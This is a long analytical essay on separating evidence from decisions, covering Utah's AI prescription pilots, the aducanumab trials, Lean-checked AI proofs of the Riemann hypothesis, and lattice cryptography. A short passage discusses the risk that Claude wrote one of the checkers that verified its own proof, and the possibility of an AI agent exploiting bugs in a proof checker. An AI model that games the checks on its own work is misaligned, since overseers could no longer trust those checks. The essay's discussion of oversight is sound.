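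After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its doctors and the software as moderate risk at most. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found potential weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had planned to measure most of them later.

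Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase. Its initial 12 months ended in October 2026, and it could continue after that only if the office granted an extension. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10 percent of cases in the second phase, but the signed agreement requires doctors to check all of them.

### What 250 clean reviews can show

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious error. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^250. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 1.2 percent, so at 95 percent confidence the true rate could still be that high. Dividing three by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer.

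| True rate of serious errors | Chance of finding none in 250 cases | Chance of finding none in 1,250 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 78% | 29% |
| 0.5% | 29% | 0.2% |
| 1.2% | 5% | Almost zero |

A rate of 1.2 percent would mean 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. After 1,250 reviews with no serious errors, the upper limit on that rate falls to about 0.24 percent, and getting it below 0.1 percent takes roughly 3,000 such reviews. This is a good argument for the second phase described in the agreement, in which a doctor checks every renewal for the next 1,000 patients.

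The calculation assumes that the reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, 250 clean reviews are consistent with a true rate of about 2.4 percent. It also assumes that later patients resemble the first 250 and that the software stays the same. If Doctronic changes the model or adds riskier drugs, the count should restart for whatever the change affects.

Utah's newer agreements set numerical conditions for each step. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, needs more than 98 percent agreement with doctors over its first 250 requests and more than 99 percent over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Nolla Health's software goes beyond renewals by writing first prescriptions for acne creams. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that doctors check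 the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 patients' afterwards. The licensing board, which Nolla consulted before the launch, chose a physician to oversee the reviews.

To advance, Nolla needs at least 95 percent agreement and must not miss any "hard stops", patients the software should send to a doctor, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The second condition is better because it targets dangerous mistakes, whereas an agreement rate counts a harmless difference over two similar creams the same as a prescription for someone who should not have the drug. But hard stops may be rare. If only ten of the first 100 patients should trigger one, the software could catch all ten and still miss up to 26 percent of hard stops in the long run. The state could fix this by also testing the software on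 several hundred invented patients who should all trigger a hard stop.

Institutions should also be able to take authority back from software. The office says that a severe adverse event in one of its diagnose-and-treat pilots, such as Nolla's, returns the system to full human review. A laboratory also goes back to human review when a control sample fails, but it finds out within hours. A bad prescription renewal may take weeks to harm someone, and the patient's hospital may not know that software issued it.

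### When review is worth its cost

Reviewing every case is worthwhile if the harm it prevents exceeds its cost. The harm prevented per case is the error rate times the share of errors the reviewer catches times the average harm of an error. If 1 percent of prescription renewals are wrong and each wrong one does $2,000 of harm, review prevents at most $20 of harm per renewal.

| Error rate | Share of errors caught | Harm per error | Value of review per case |
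|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | $2,000 | $6 |
| 1% | 90% | $2,000 | $18 |
| 0.1% | 90% | $2,000 | $1.80 |
| 0.1% | 30% | $200,000 | $60 |

If a review costs $10, using a doctor who catches 30 percent of errors produces a net loss of $4 a case, while using one who catches 90 percent produces a net gain of $8. A company can measure what share of errors a doctor catches by planting unsafe requests among the real ones.

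An assessment of human review should count the patient's wait and the appropriate renewals that a reviewer wrongly stops. The memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year, so delay can do harm. Doctronic also has a commercial reason to end routine review, because its $4 fee pays for only 72 seconds of a doctor's time at $200 an hour.

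The third row of the table shows why even careful review of every case may stop being worthwhile as software improves. The fourth shows why review should not end for every drug at once. Wrongly renewing an allergy tablet may do almost no harm, but wrongly renewing a blood thinner can cause bleeding in the brain, so for blood thinners even a mediocre reviewer is worth paying for. For apixaban, a blood thinner, the office proposed asking about bleeding before every refill, referring any warning sign to a doctor, and requiring a visit to a physician at about day 90. At that visit the physician can order a kidney test, which would catch errors that no review of the software's notes could find.

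## Stopping a clinical trial early

Laboratory software releases a blood result as soon as the result passes every rule. Clinical trials also use numerical rules set in advance, such as one for ending a trial halfway if the drug has little chance of succeeding, but meeting such a rule does not normally end the trial. A committee reviews the results and advises the company, which then decides. In March 2019 Biogen took such advice and stopped two trials of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, but later that year it concluded that one of them had been succeeding.

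### Who sees the results

In a typical large drug trial, patients receive either the drug or a placebo at random, and neither they nor their doctors know which. While the trial is running, very few people see "unblinded" data, meaning results separated by treatment. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) divides the work roughly as follows.

| Step | Who does it | What they see during the trial |
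|---|---|---|
| Evidence | An independent statistician | Results by treatment group |
| Recommendation | The data monitoring committee | Results by treatment group |
| Decision | The sponsor, usually the drug's maker | Combined figures, such as how many patients have enrolled or dropped out |
| Execution | The investigators, who treat the patients | Their own patients |

A data monitoring committee consists mostly of doctors who know the disease, with at least one statistician. The sponsor usually appoints and pays the members, but they should have no other continuing financial relationship with it or its direct competitors. People known for strong views on the treatment are usually unsuitable too. The idea dates from 1967, when advisers to the US National Heart Institute doubted that people running a trial could judge its early results objectively. American rules require a committee only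 for some emergency research on patients who cannot consent, but the FDA strongly recommends one whenever patients risk death or serious harm.

The committee may recommend that the sponsor continue the trial, change it, suspend it or stop it. Usually it recommends continuing, and its report can then be a single sentence. The sponsor makes the final decision on stopping.

### Why the company stays blind

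The company has a financial motive to adjust a trial that is going badly, but honest people can also damage a trial if they know its interim results. The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft international guideline, warns that investigators and patients who learn that a drug looks weak so far may conclude that it does not work, when the weak results may only be due to chance. Fewer patients may then enrol and more may drop out, making the final result unreliable in a way that statistical analysis cannot correct afterwards.

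A sponsor that has not seen its trial's results can also respond to outside news without anyone suspecting it of trying to rescue a poor result. For example, it can change the trial if a similar drug turns out to damage the liver.

Keeping interim results secret takes care. The FDA counts data separated by treatment group as unblinded, even if the groups are labelled only A and B. A change to the trial can also reveal the results. If the sponsor uses a formula to enlarge the trial according to how well the drug is doing, anyone who knows the formula and the new size can work out the effect. E20 suggests allowing only a few possible sizes, so that each is compatible with many different results.

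This seems to conflict with the principle from *Morgan* that the one who decides must hear, but mostly when the committee recommends continuing. The existing plan then stays in place, and the sponsor has little to decide. If the committee recommends stopping, E20 allows it to show the main results to designated company staff who are separate from the trial team, so that they can make a real decision.

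### Conditional power

Statisticians summarise the difference between drug and placebo with a test statistic, Z, which is the difference divided by its standard error (roughly, how much chance alone would typically move it). If the drug does nothing, Z will be above 1.96 at the end of the trial only 2.5 percent of the time, so 1.96 is a common threshold for success.

Conditional power is the probability that the final Z will pass the threshold, given the data so far and an assumption about the drug's effect in the rest of the trial. For a threshold of 1.96 the formula is:

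CP = Φ[(Z√t + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t)]

Here *t* is the fraction of the data already collected, Z is the current test statistic, and θ is the average final Z of a full trial if the assumed effect is true. Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. The data collected so far contribute Z√t to the final Z. The remaining data should add θ(1 − t) on average, with a standard deviation of √(1 − t).

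Suppose a trial is halfway through and Z is 0.5. The first half contributes 0.5 × 0.707, or about 0.35, to the final Z. If the observed trend continues, the second half should add another 0.35, for a final Z of about 0.71, well below the 1.96 needed for significance. The gap is 1.77 standard deviations of the second half's contribution, so the trial has about a 4 percent chance of reaching 1.96.

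The designers, however, expected a better drug. They made the trial large enough to have a 90 percent chance of success if the drug had its planned effect, which requires a θ of 3.24. On that assumption, the second half should add 1.62, bringing the total to 1.97, and conditional power is about 51 percent.

| Assumed effect in the second half | Conditional power |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| The observed trend | 4% |
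| Half the planned effect | 13% |
| The planned effect | 51% |

A rule to stop below 20 percent would therefore end this trial or let it continue, depending on which effect its designers told the statistician to assume. Neither the planned effect nor the current trend is clearly the right choice. The planned effect looks optimistic because the effect observed so far is smaller, but the trend is very uncertain. If the trial was designed to detect a 10-point improvement, a Z of 0.5 at halfway means an estimated improvement of about 2.2 points with a margin of error of 8.6 points, so the planned 10 points is still just inside the range.

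Gallo and Roychoudhury (2023), in *Challenges in Implementing Futility Schemes, with Reference to Aducanumab*, warn against casually reading conditional power as the chance that a trial will succeed, because nobody knows the true effect. Predictive probability averages conditional power over many possible effects, giving more weight to those that fit the data. This avoids having to pick one effect, but the average may still include effects much better or worse than the true one.

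The 20 percent threshold is also a choice. Gallo and Roychoudhury calculate that applying the rule halfway through a trial, using the observed trend, would flag 9.2 percent of trials in which the drug works exactly as well as planned. They consider that aggressive. A lower threshold would flag fewer good drugs but keep more patients in trials of ineffective ones. The calculation is mechanical, but someone has to decide how to weigh these two errors.

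### Binding and non-binding rules

A futility rule is a rule for stopping a trial that is unlikely to succeed. It can be binding, so that the sponsor must stop when the trial meets the stopping criterion, or non-binding, so that the sponsor may continue. The choice affects how strong the final result has to be.

Some trials of useless drugs look bad at halfway and then finish above 1.96 by luck. Stopping those trials at halfway prevents these false positives, so if the rule is binding, the designers can lower the final threshold. With the 20 percent rule based on the observed trend, they could lower it from 1.96 to about 1.86 and still keep the false-positive rate at 2.5 percent, but only if everyone obeys the rule.

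| Futility rule | Final threshold | False positives if the sponsor always obeys | False positives if the sponsor never obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | 1.86 | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| Non-binding | 1.96 | 2.1% | 2.5% |

If people are allowed to ignore a rule to stop, the trial's designers must calculate the false-positive rate as though people will ignore it. This makes it slightly harder for a drug that works to pass. E20 generally recommends this approach anyway, because the decision to stop may depend on side effects or other results that the formula leaves out.

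Each extra look at the data raises the chance that a useless drug will appear effective, so the designers have to set the threshold for stopping early for success beforehand, and it is usually strict. Committees generally require less proof to stop a trial when the drug seems harmful.

### Biogen stops two trials

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In 2015 Biogen began two essentially identical trials, ENGAGE and EMERGE, which together enrolled 3,285 people with early symptoms. Each trial compared a low and a high dose with a placebo over 78 weeks. The main measure was a dementia scale with a worst possible score of 18. A clinician rates six areas, such as memory and personal care, from 0 to 3 and adds the ratings.

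The plan included a futility analysis after about half the patients had finished. A trial could count as futile if its conditional power was below 20 percent. The assumed effect for the rest of each trial was an estimate pooled from both trials.

In the data available in December 2018, patients on the high dose had declined 18 percent less than the placebo group in EMERGE, but 15 percent more in ENGAGE. Conditional power was 12 percent for EMERGE and zero for ENGAGE. The data monitoring committee recommended ending both trials, and Biogen's leadership accepted the recommendation.

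There was a good case for doing so. When two trials have the same design, a difference between them is often due to chance, and the pooled estimate is more precise than either alone. Gallo and Roychoudhury calculate that pooling halves the risk of wrongly flagging an effective drug, from 9.2 to 4.6 percent. Earlier drugs of the same type had not convincingly shown a benefit. Aducanumab could also cause brain swelling, and it is hard to justify exposing patients to that risk for a drug that appears not to work.

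But pooling is a poor method when the trials differ. If the drug has its full planned effect in one trial and none in the other, the chance of flagging the trial where it works rises to 17 percent. The FDA later asked for the calculation to be redone using each trial's own estimate, and EMERGE's conditional power came out at 59 percent. The trials may have differed because Biogen changed the dosing rules partway through so that more patients could reach the higher dose, and this affected more people in EMERGE. Later patients might therefore have done better than earlier ones, which the formula did not allow for.

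The threshold allowed stopping but did not require it, so the committee could have advised Biogen to wait a few months and look again. Gallo and Roychoudhury think the disagreement between the trials was the kind of anomaly that could justify waiting, though they acknowledge they don't know everything the committee saw. In June 2019, with the benefit of hindsight, the FDA told Biogen that it would have been better not to declare futility.

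### One success out of two

The trials had continued to collect data between December 2018 and the announcement in March. When Biogen added these data, the high dose's advantage in EMERGE grew to 22 percent, and its disadvantage in ENGAGE shrank to 2 percent. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab* reports that patients in EMERGE worsened by 1.74 points on placebo and by 1.35 on the high dose, which gives the 22 percent difference. If the drug did nothing, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise about 1.2 percent of the time. Biogen decided to seek approval, which NeurologyLive's *Aducanumab Heads to the FDA After Biogen Analysis Proves Positive* called a "surprising reversal".

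The company got this result using the analysis it had specified before the trials ended, and it could cite the dosing change as a reason ENGAGE had failed. But it offered this explanation after seeing the data, and it had two chances to succeed. If a drug is useless, the chance that at least one of two trials passes the 2.5 percent test is 1 − 0.975², or about 4.9 percent. The chance that both pass is about 0.06 percent, or one in 1,600, so one success in two trials is much weaker evidence than two. Completing EMERGE might have given a clearer answer, but it was too late to restart.

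### The advisory committee votes

The next recommendation came from a different committee, one of the FDA's standing panels of outside experts. Its function is to provide "advice and recommendations", according to the FDA's *Peripheral and Central Nervous System Drugs Advisory Committee; Notice of Meeting* (2020). The FDA makes the decision. The panel met on 6 November 2020 and voted on four questions, as BioSpace (2020) and Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab* report.

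| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is EMERGE strong evidence, if ENGAGE is disregarded? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does an earlier, smaller trial support it? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the disease's underlying biology? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Taking everything together, can EMERGE serve as the main evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The FDA took a side in its briefing document, arguing that the failure of ENGAGE did not cancel the success of EMERGE, though its own statistical reviewers dissented and wanted a new trial, according to Pink Sheet's *Biogen's Aducanumab*. The FDA and Biogen had written the document jointly. *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* (Oakes, 2020) reports that some committee members found it hard to tell the agency's view from the company's, and that the committee also objected to how the FDA had framed the questions.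 The consumer group Public Citizen (2020) complained to the health department's inspector general that such close collaboration had compromised the reviewers' independence.

The first question was particularly odd because it asked experts to judge one trial while disregarding an almost identical one that had failed. But it separated doubts about EMERGE itself from doubts about the conflict between the trials, and eight members were still unconvinced. The committee may have given too little weight to EMERGE's secondary results. Patients on the high dose also did better on three other scales of thinking and daily living, and the FDA's clinical reviewer found the trial exceptionally persuasive.

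### The FDA approves the drug anyway

The FDA's staff also disagreed with one another, according to the agency's approval memo (FDA, 2021). Clinical reviewer Krudys and the clinical pharmacology team recommended ordinary approval. Statistical reviewer Massie recommended against approval because one large trial had succeeded but another had failed, and later exploratory analyses could not make up for that failure.

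On 7 June 2021 the FDA chose a third course, accelerated approval. For serious diseases, this route lets a company show a convincing effect on something "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit" instead of proving that patients feel or function better. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. The FDA accepted the removal of amyloid plaques, which the drug had clearly achieved in all three trials, including ENGAGE, as that effect.

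The FDA argued that accelerated approval exists for this kind of uncertainty. Millions of Americans had the disease, and no approved drug acted on its underlying biology. During another long trial, people would have declined without a treatment that might have helped them. The advisory committee had also viewed the drug's biological effect more favourably than anything else it considered.

The main objection is that ENGAGE also counts against the plaque theory, because its high-dose patients lost amyloid but did no better than those on placebo. Massie found no compelling link between how much plaque individual patients lost and how they fared. *FDA-Approved Passive Immunization Treatments Against Aβ in Alzheimer's Disease*, a 2026 review, adds that the approval covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had enrolled only people at an early stage. Three committee members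 resigned in protest, and the FDA's acting commissioner, Janet Woodcock, asked for an independent investigation of the agency's dealings with Biogen, according to *Conventional Versus New Treatment*.

Unlike the DOGE staff who cancelled the humanities grants, the FDA had legal authority to decide, so it could overrule the committee. It published its reasons along with its own statistician's dissent. In *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease*, a letter to the committee's chair on the day of the decision, Dunn (2021) thanked the members for their "invaluable" input. The narrower, procedural problem is that none of the committee's four votes was about whether removing plaques would probably help patients, which the approval depended on. The FDA could have called the committee back to ask about this.

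### Biogen withdraws it

Insurers could still refuse to pay for the drug after it was approved. In April 2022 Medicare limited coverage of aducanumab to patients in clinical trials, which left the drug with almost no market. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial. Biogen decided this itself, without an advisory committee vote or an FDA order. It said it was moving resources to other Alzheimer's treatments and that its reasons were unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

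Biogen did not have to keep selling a drug that few people bought, and by then patients had an alternative. Lecanemab, another antibody that removes amyloid, had modestly slowed decline in a completed trial and received traditional approval in 2023. That makes the FDA's reliance on plaque reduction look more reasonable than it did in 2021, though it does not show that aducanumab works. Because Biogen ended the confirmatory trial, it never produced the evidence the FDA had counted on to resolve that question.

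The question behind the committee's last vote now applies to drugs more generally. In June 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance that shifts the emphasis from two good trials to one good trial plus confirmatory evidence, which could include early clinical data or biological findings, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness*. This would save time and spare some patients a placebo. But the FDA conceded in its memo on aducanumab that EMERGE and the small early trial might have been enough if ENGAGE had not existed. Biogen's application would then have looked stronger, although the drug would have been the same. If companies need only one large trial, the FDA should ask them to explain, before anyone knows the first trial's results, why a second is unnecessary.

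## AI proofs in mathematics and cryptography

Anyone can check a mathematical proof step by step, and a computer can now do the checking. The FDA reviewers who disagreed about aducanumab had no comparable way to settle who was right. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Specialists declared it correct a day later, though none of them could have read all of it.

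In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that every zero of the zeta function is either a negative even number or a complex number with real part 1/2. This would limit how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed. Datta (2026) notes in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that there are 78,498 primes below a million, and that an estimate due to Gauss gives about 78,627. If Riemann was right, the error in such estimates never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 when the limit is a million.

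Alpöge chose the general approach, but he wrote in the announcement that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). He published computer code and a four-page note because a written version would have exceeded 250,000 pages. He conceded in a footnote that his account of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

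When Michael McDonald could not explain why NEH had cancelled particular grants, the judge took it as a sign that someone else had decided. That mattered because a grant cancellation is valid only if the right person made it. Alpöge's difficulty in explaining his proof does not affect whether the theorem is true, since that does not depend on who proved it.

### What the checker establishes

Alpöge's code is in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. An author writes definitions, a statement and a proof, which a large part of Lean translates into a minimal logical language. A small part called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can confirm that a company's accounts add up without knowing its business.

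The kernel does not check whether a statement means what its author intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example on his blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). By Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Someone might write in Lean that it has no solutions in natural numbers. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

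That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody could complete a proof. A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author accidentally required n to be both more than 3 and less than 3, no such n would exist, so the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

### How the Lean community certified the proof

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Buzzard published four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean". The communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, used them as their criteria in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

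| Question | What the checkers did |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | They used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a flaw in Lean? | Several checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof |

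Mathlib's statement is short enough to read. For every complex number s, if zeta is 0 at s, and s is neither 1 nor of the form −2(n + 1) for a natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2. The "+ 1" is needed because n can be zero, as in Buzzard's example. The statement excludes 1 because zeta has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one by convention. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), by Loeffler and Stoll, described this statement more than a year before the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit their argument.

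The checkers also had to rule out hidden assumptions. A Lean author can declare something true without proving it, or leave a gap with a placeholder, but Lean lists both among the axioms the theorem depends on. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found only Lean's three standard axioms and compiled all 175,187 files without an error. He also compared 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte, which showed that no one had altered the definition of zeta.

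The kernel itself could have a bug. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents helped to find several in 2026. Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers, including con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. A compiler bug could still affect con-leche, so they also made a version in another language, Rust.

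Claude helped to produce the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and also wrote con-leche, one of the programs that checked it. It wrote con-leche and the program's consistency proof under the close supervision of Breitner, a Lean developer. Sutherland also ran his checks with Claude's coding tool. This overlap would be a serious weakness if the certification depended on con-leche alone, but Lean's official kernel and an older independent checker, nanoda, also accepted the proof. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

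Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, did so and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). His checks also covered the generalized hypothesis, which extends Riemann's claim to a family of functions, and a later version of the proof with 76,000 lines instead of 17 million.

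The ability to repeat a check matters more here than the checkers' reputation. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After four years, a panel of twelve referees was only "99%" sure of the proof, according to Xataka. Hales worked from 2003 to 2014 on a version that a computer could check. Readers of the journal had to trust the referees' judgement, but nobody has to trust Sutherland's because the check can be repeated.

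### Correct proofs of something else

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to check because it fits on one line and Mathlib already had it. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, for which the company Axiom produced a computer-checked proof, is much harder to check. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions behind it, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the exceptional groups carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is good evidence that the definitions don't make the theorem false, but weaker evidence that they don't make it too easy to prove.

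The Lean code published with a paper sometimes proves less than readers may assume. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. By Buzzard's count, the code for about 38 did not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered more, so a reader who saw "checked in Lean" had to open the file to learn what Lean had checked.

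A paper and its code can also contain different arguments. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). If he is right, the theorem has been proved, but people who read the paper are not reading the argument that the computer checked.

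The dispute over Yang–Mills theory, which describes forces between particles, is about what counts as a solution to the prize problem. OpenAI proved that a form of the theory exists. The physicist Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that, under the official description of the problem, proving that this form exists doesn't count unless the solver also proves further properties. Checking the proof in Lean cannot resolve the dispute, since both sides can accept the theorem and still disagree about whether it meets that description.

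### Who awards the prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offers $1 million for a solution to each of seven mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Its rules separate advice from decisions, much as the FDA's do.

1. The solution must appear in a qualifying publication. The institute does not accept submissions directly.
2. At least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept the solution.
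3. The institute's scientific advisers decide whether to examine it, with the help of specialists, and make a recommendation.
4. The institute's directors decide whether to award the prize.

If a journal published a written proof in June 2027, the directors could consider it in June 2029 at the earliest. The institute has not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In a statement quoted in HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, he called the announcement historic but said the way to "a place of real understanding" would be "long and difficult".

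The institute has made only one such award, for the Poincaré conjecture. Grigori Perelman posted his proof online in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. Other mathematicians spent years filling in the details. The institute offered him the prize in 2010, and he refused it. Neither the delay nor his refusal affected whether the proof was correct.

The two-year wait gives mathematicians time to find mistakes. Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean has largely served that purpose, so this reason for waiting is weaker than it was for Perelman's proof. But "general acceptance" could mean either that mathematicians believe the theorem or that they understand why it is true. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, said that the proof would very likely satisfy him because it had passed the computer check, but that he still had "to do the work".

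The directors also have to decide who deserves the credit, which a proof checker cannot determine. Alpöge steered the search, and Claude supplied many of the crucial steps. The institute would do well to use the wait to write a rule for such cases, preferably one that does not depend on how modestly the human author describes his own part. Waiting until 2029 does little harm, since the delay does not affect whether the theorem is true.

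### An attack on lattice cryptography

Delay can do more harm in cryptography, where an attacker may use a discovery before defenders have responded. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found, with proofs checked in Lean. The Record (2026) reports in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the papers concern lattice cryptography.

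A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Lattice systems hide a secret so that an attacker would have to find a grid point very close to a given position, which is hard in so many dimensions. Governments and companies are adopting these systems because a large quantum computer could break older ones such as RSA. Three of Anthropic's papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes a new quantum attack on certain "structured" lattices, whose repeating pattern keeps keys short but can also help an attacker.

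| Role | Who performed it |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Anthropic and its Claude model, with proofs that Lean checked |
| Judging what it means, and recommending | The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers |
| Deciding on the US standards | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with the Secretary of Commerce's approval for new federal standards |
| Execution | The agencies and companies that install and update the software |

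The panel published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. It found that the attack does not break NIST's two main lattice standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. It expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to the new systems. On 3 December NIST announced in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

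Neither Anthropic nor the panel had the power to change a standard, however good Anthropic's proofs were. NIST's announcement made no changes, but it was still a decision, and NIST will have to answer for it if an attacker breaks ML-KEM.

### Why the theorem does not settle what to do

The new algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, so for large enough problems it is much faster than an exponential-time algorithm. This describes how the running time grows with the size of the problem, which is not enough to determine how long an attack on a real system would take. The formulas below illustrate the difference. They are invented and are not Anthropic's. In them, n is the size of the problem and log is the logarithm to base 2.

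| Growth of the running time | Formula | Steps when n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | n³ | 2³⁰, about a billion |
| Quasi-polynomial | 2^((log n)²) | 2¹⁰⁰ |
| Quasi-polynomial | 2^((log n)³) | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| Exponential | 2^(n/4) | 2²⁵⁶ |

A computer that performs a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years for 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The second quasi-polynomial method is slower than the exponential one at this size and becomes faster only when n exceeds about 9,000. Lean can confirm the formula in a theorem, but cryptographers must still plug in the sizes real systems use, check whether those systems have the structure the attack needs, and estimate the resources each step would need on a quantum computer.

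The panel's expectation that the attack will improve is a forecast based on experience of how such research develops, and no proof checker could verify it. It may still matter more to NIST than the theorem does, because a standard has to last for decades.

Replacing ML-KEM and ML-DSA would also have drawbacks. NIST already has a signature standard that does not use lattices, SLH-DSA, but its shortest signatures in the 2024 version are 7,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 for ML-DSA. The larger size may not matter for a software update that a company signs once, but it could for a small device that signs messages all day. Going back to RSA would be worse, because researchers have known since 1994 how a quantum computer could break it in polynomial time.

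Many organisations combine a lattice system with an older one, so that an attacker has to break both. This protects them if someone finds a way to break the lattice system on an ordinary computer, but it gives little protection against Anthropic's kind of attack, because a quantum computer powerful enough to run it could probably break the older system too. Combining lattices with another quantum-resistant method would be a better hedge. In 2025 NIST chose one such method, HQC, as a backup for ML-KEM.

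The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule for deciding when to act adds the number of years data must stay secret to the number of years the replacement will take. If the total exceeds the number of years until an attack becomes practical, the organisation is already late, because someone can copy encrypted data today and decrypt it later. A hospital that must protect records for 20 years and needs five years to replace its systems should act now if it expects a practical attack within 25 years. A shop that needs to protect a card number for three years and can update its software in one has much more time.

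Signatures are usually less urgent to replace than encryption. A forger who breaks ML-DSA in 2040 can't use forged signatures to get into a system that stopped accepting ML-DSA in 2035. The same theorem may therefore justify replacing a hospital's encryption this year but leaving its signatures alone. Similarly, one risk score could justify different bail cut-offs, depending on how much risk a court accepts.

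Officials sometimes ask people to act on evidence that outsiders cannot check. In the same week as NIST's statement, US officials urged faster replacement of current cryptography because of unpublished discoveries about it, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discoveries were separate from Anthropic's work, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). There is good reason for secrecy, since publishing the details could help attackers. But a company that speeds up its replacement on this advice has to rely on the officials' judgement about both the discovery and the response, whereas it could at least have the proofs in Anthropic's papers checked.

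## Payments, trades and software changes

A sound decision to pay a bill or replace an organisation's encryption can still go wrong when someone carries it out. Companies control execution mainly by splitting it between people. One employee enters a payment, another approves it, and the system sends the money only after both steps.

This is called separation of duties. A dishonest clerk then needs an accomplice, and a second person can catch typing errors. Two other controls limit the damage when separation of duties fails. A spending limit caps how much a person or program can commit, in one transaction or in total. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions needed for the task. For example, a clerk who enters invoices should not be able to change suppliers' bank details.

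### Citibank repays Revlon's loan by mistake

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020 it meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent them $894 million of its own money, the entire outstanding principal, three years before the loan was due. The Second Circuit's *In Re Citibank August 11, 2020* (2022) describes how this happened.

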